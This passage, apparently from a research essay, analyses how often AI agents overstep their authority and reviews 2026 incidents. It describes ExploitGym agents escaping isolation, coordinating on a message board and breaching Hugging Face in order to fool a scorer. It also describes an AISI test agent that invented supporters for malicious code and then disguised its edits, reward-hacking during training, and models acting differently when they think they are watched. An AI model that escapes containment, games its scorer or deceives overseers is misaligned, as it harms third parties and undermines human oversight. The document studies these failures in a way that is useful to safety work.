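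Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in a product that asks the user before continuing, and in up to 27.7% of runs in more permissive products. Within a single product, the largest difference between models was 15.9 percentage points. A company that switched to a safer model could therefore still have more accidents if it also switched to a product that asks for permission less often.

Written limits also helped. In one set of paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% when the prompt did not specify what it was allowed to touch, and in none when it did. As with Tang and colleagues' safety guidelines, pointing out the issue made the agent behave much better. Qu and colleagues warn that tests which state the limits in the prompt therefore measure whether an agent can follow a list, not whether it can work out for itself what is off limits. An agent exploring something new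 usually has to work out the limits itself.

### Simulated tools and suspicious models

Researchers can't risk a real company's records to test whether an agent would damage them, so they use simulated tools or sealed copies of real systems. A simulation includes only the consequences that its makers anticipated or its language model generated. An agent might look safe because the simulation left out a side effect, or reckless because a simulated tool behaved in a way no real one would.

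Capable models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. At the Seoul workshop, Lu Wang of the University of Michigan reported that models complied with instructions more when they believed someone was watching, and that the difference grew as the stated chance of being watched rose. A model that is better at spotting tests could therefore score higher on safety without being any safer in use. Changyi Li of Fudan University reported that models which looked safe in ordinary conditions did worse under pressure, and that stronger models sometimes did worse than weaker ones.

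Even a perfectly realistic test of this kind would mainly measure the chance that an action goes wrong. Chen and colleagues count an emptied text file and a corrupted database as one harmful success each. They also give the older and newer models the same tasks and access, which is necessary for a fair comparison but leaves out the wider access that operators give to models they trust more. If Claude Opus 5 causes damage in 56% of tasks and its predecessor did so in 72%, the error rate has fallen by about a fifth. Operators would cancel that gain by giving the new model work in which the average accident did 29% more harm.

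## Unsanctioned actions by frontier agents in 2026

In 2026, several agents under test attacked real computer systems that their operators had not authorised them to touch. Better prediction could have prevented these actions only where the agents did not foresee the harm. What these cases show about capability also depends on whether a weaker model could have done the same and how badly people had set up the tests.

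### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a program by using a particular flaw. The agents worked in environments cut off from the internet, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out by exploiting flaws in an internal software store. They then found login details exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

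Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were using an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

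OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't let them in. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they believed the automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could contain clues about the scorer.

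METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. On either account, the agents broke in to find something out, so this was harmful within-episode exploration. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

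As METR understands it, OpenAI never had a scorer read the records, as the agents had expected it to, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. An agent with this information would still have cheated, but it would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

### What the agents foresaw

METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings are evidence against an earlier report, from late July, that the AI had not known it was hacking and was just completing a task (Fortune, 2026).

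A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen login details. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent objected. METR found that such scruples rarely made much difference. In about 1,300 records, it found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

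So the agents mostly knew they lacked permission and acted anyway. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, recognising a problem seldom led an agent to avoid it. One weakness in METR's evidence is that the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

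The agents could weigh risks carefully when their own tasks were at stake. One planned an experiment on the scorer but called it off after estimating that the result had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its own task. Few agents considered harm to Hugging Face as seriously.

When agents really didn't know what an action would do, they mostly harmed themselves. One tried to force its environment to restart, without knowing whether it would survive, and stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, and they became much more cautious. A lone agent could not have learned this and carried on, but these agents could see another disappear, unlike the earlier robot, which knew only its own record.

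Sharing information therefore made exploration safer for the group, but it also made the agents more dangerous to others, because once one agent had found a way into Hugging Face and another had posted the method on the board, hundreds of agents could use it.

### Skill, persistence and what training rewarded

The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a route through several companies' systems, which a much weaker model probably could not have done. METR thinks that by working together, the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time.

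General capability doesn't fully explain the attacks, though. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and about 5% on Sol, yet OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. It had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work well with other agents. One Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had found. These percentages don't show how often each model's agents misbehaved, because the only published total is "at least tens of thousands" of agents across several models. If OpenAI ran far fewer Sol agents than research-model agents, the Sol agents may have been just as likely to join the attacks.

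When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the training signal had rewarded this kind of exploration. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the page it was using had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, discovered that it had far more control over the computer than its designers had intended, changed the time, and received a reward. Such out-of-bounds probing became more frequent over part of the training. This supports the worry that training gives agents little guidance on whether new methods are acceptable, since here the training signal favoured unacceptable ones.

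According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

### Missed warnings

People had several chances to prevent the breach. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get through the software store to files its task required. It failed, leaving only a stray file. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, partly by using information from an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were misusing the store, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' traffic took the store down. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next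 day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed signals as the main finding of OpenAI's report.

The set-up affected how the models behaved. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A separate system that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI checked. These are the company's own results, but they fit the earlier finding that the software around a model can matter more than the model.

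Impossible tasks gave the agents a motive and weak barriers gave them an opportunity, but these don't explain why agents that recognised the boundary crossed it. A less capable model in the same faulty set-up might have been just as willing to cross it but got no further than the agent did on 8 May.

### Open internet access in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem later in July. It gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and with the developers' cybersecurity filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The breakdown by model, partly worked out by subtraction, is:

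| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI has found no evidence that the agents caused real harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

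The agent evidently foresaw that people would object, since it invented supporters and, when someone challenged its code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But AISI cannot say when the agent understood that the people were real, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. An agent can correctly predict how people will react even if it is wrong about whether they are real. If this agent was wrong about that, its error was partly a failure to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

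The table is weak evidence that only the strongest models take such actions. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each. The Mythos 5 runs were also not independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Other tests show that overstepping is widespread. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating here meant taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly prohibited.

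Mistakes by the testers again explain part of what happened. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. In other runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed. Out-Law notes that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet, though OpenAI says the prompt did list the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits.

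AISI also says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The newer models could do much more with the same access.

Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April.

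### Two models on the same tests

The best evidence on capability comes from running different models under the same conditions. OpenAI began releasing a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September, and testers have compared it with Sol in several ways:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target in a difficult or impossible task (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
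| Completed an unrequested simulated attack (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first result is from OpenAI's announcement of Astra, which describes a test based on the Hugging Face breach. The second is from the model's system card, where OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. The more capable model was safer on these two measures, but not in every respect. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for login details in the coding simulation.

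AISI's result suggests the opposite. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off. Astra was more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Astra could have completed AISI's unrequested attack more often than Sol because it is a better hacker, even if both were equally willing to attempt it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on the easy challenges in one set of hacking tests rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. If both models had attempted AISI's attack in 45% of runs and succeeded at those rates, Sol would have completed it in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 28%, close to the actual results. The 45% is invented and Irregular used different tasks, so the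 calculation shows only that greater skill could produce a gap of this size.

It is also possible that Astra learned to respect limits in situations like the Hugging Face breach but did not apply the lesson well in others. OpenAI also cannot count on each new version doing better. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

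### Incidents without denominators

Serious incidents seem to have become more common in 2026, but a count alone can't show whether agents have become more likely to cause harm. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. Calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks agents attempted, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI's coding simulation is an exception. Astra drew a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks and Sol about once in 740, so operators who gave Astra three times as many such tasks as Sol would see more flags from Astra, despite its lower rate.

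When agents communicate, even a known rate of unsanctioned actions is hard to interpret. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's experiments. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many agents joined after seeing what others had found, so the 700 decisions were not independent. A developer that tested each agent alone might therefore record a low rate of unsanctioned actions and have little warning of what a thousand agents would do together.
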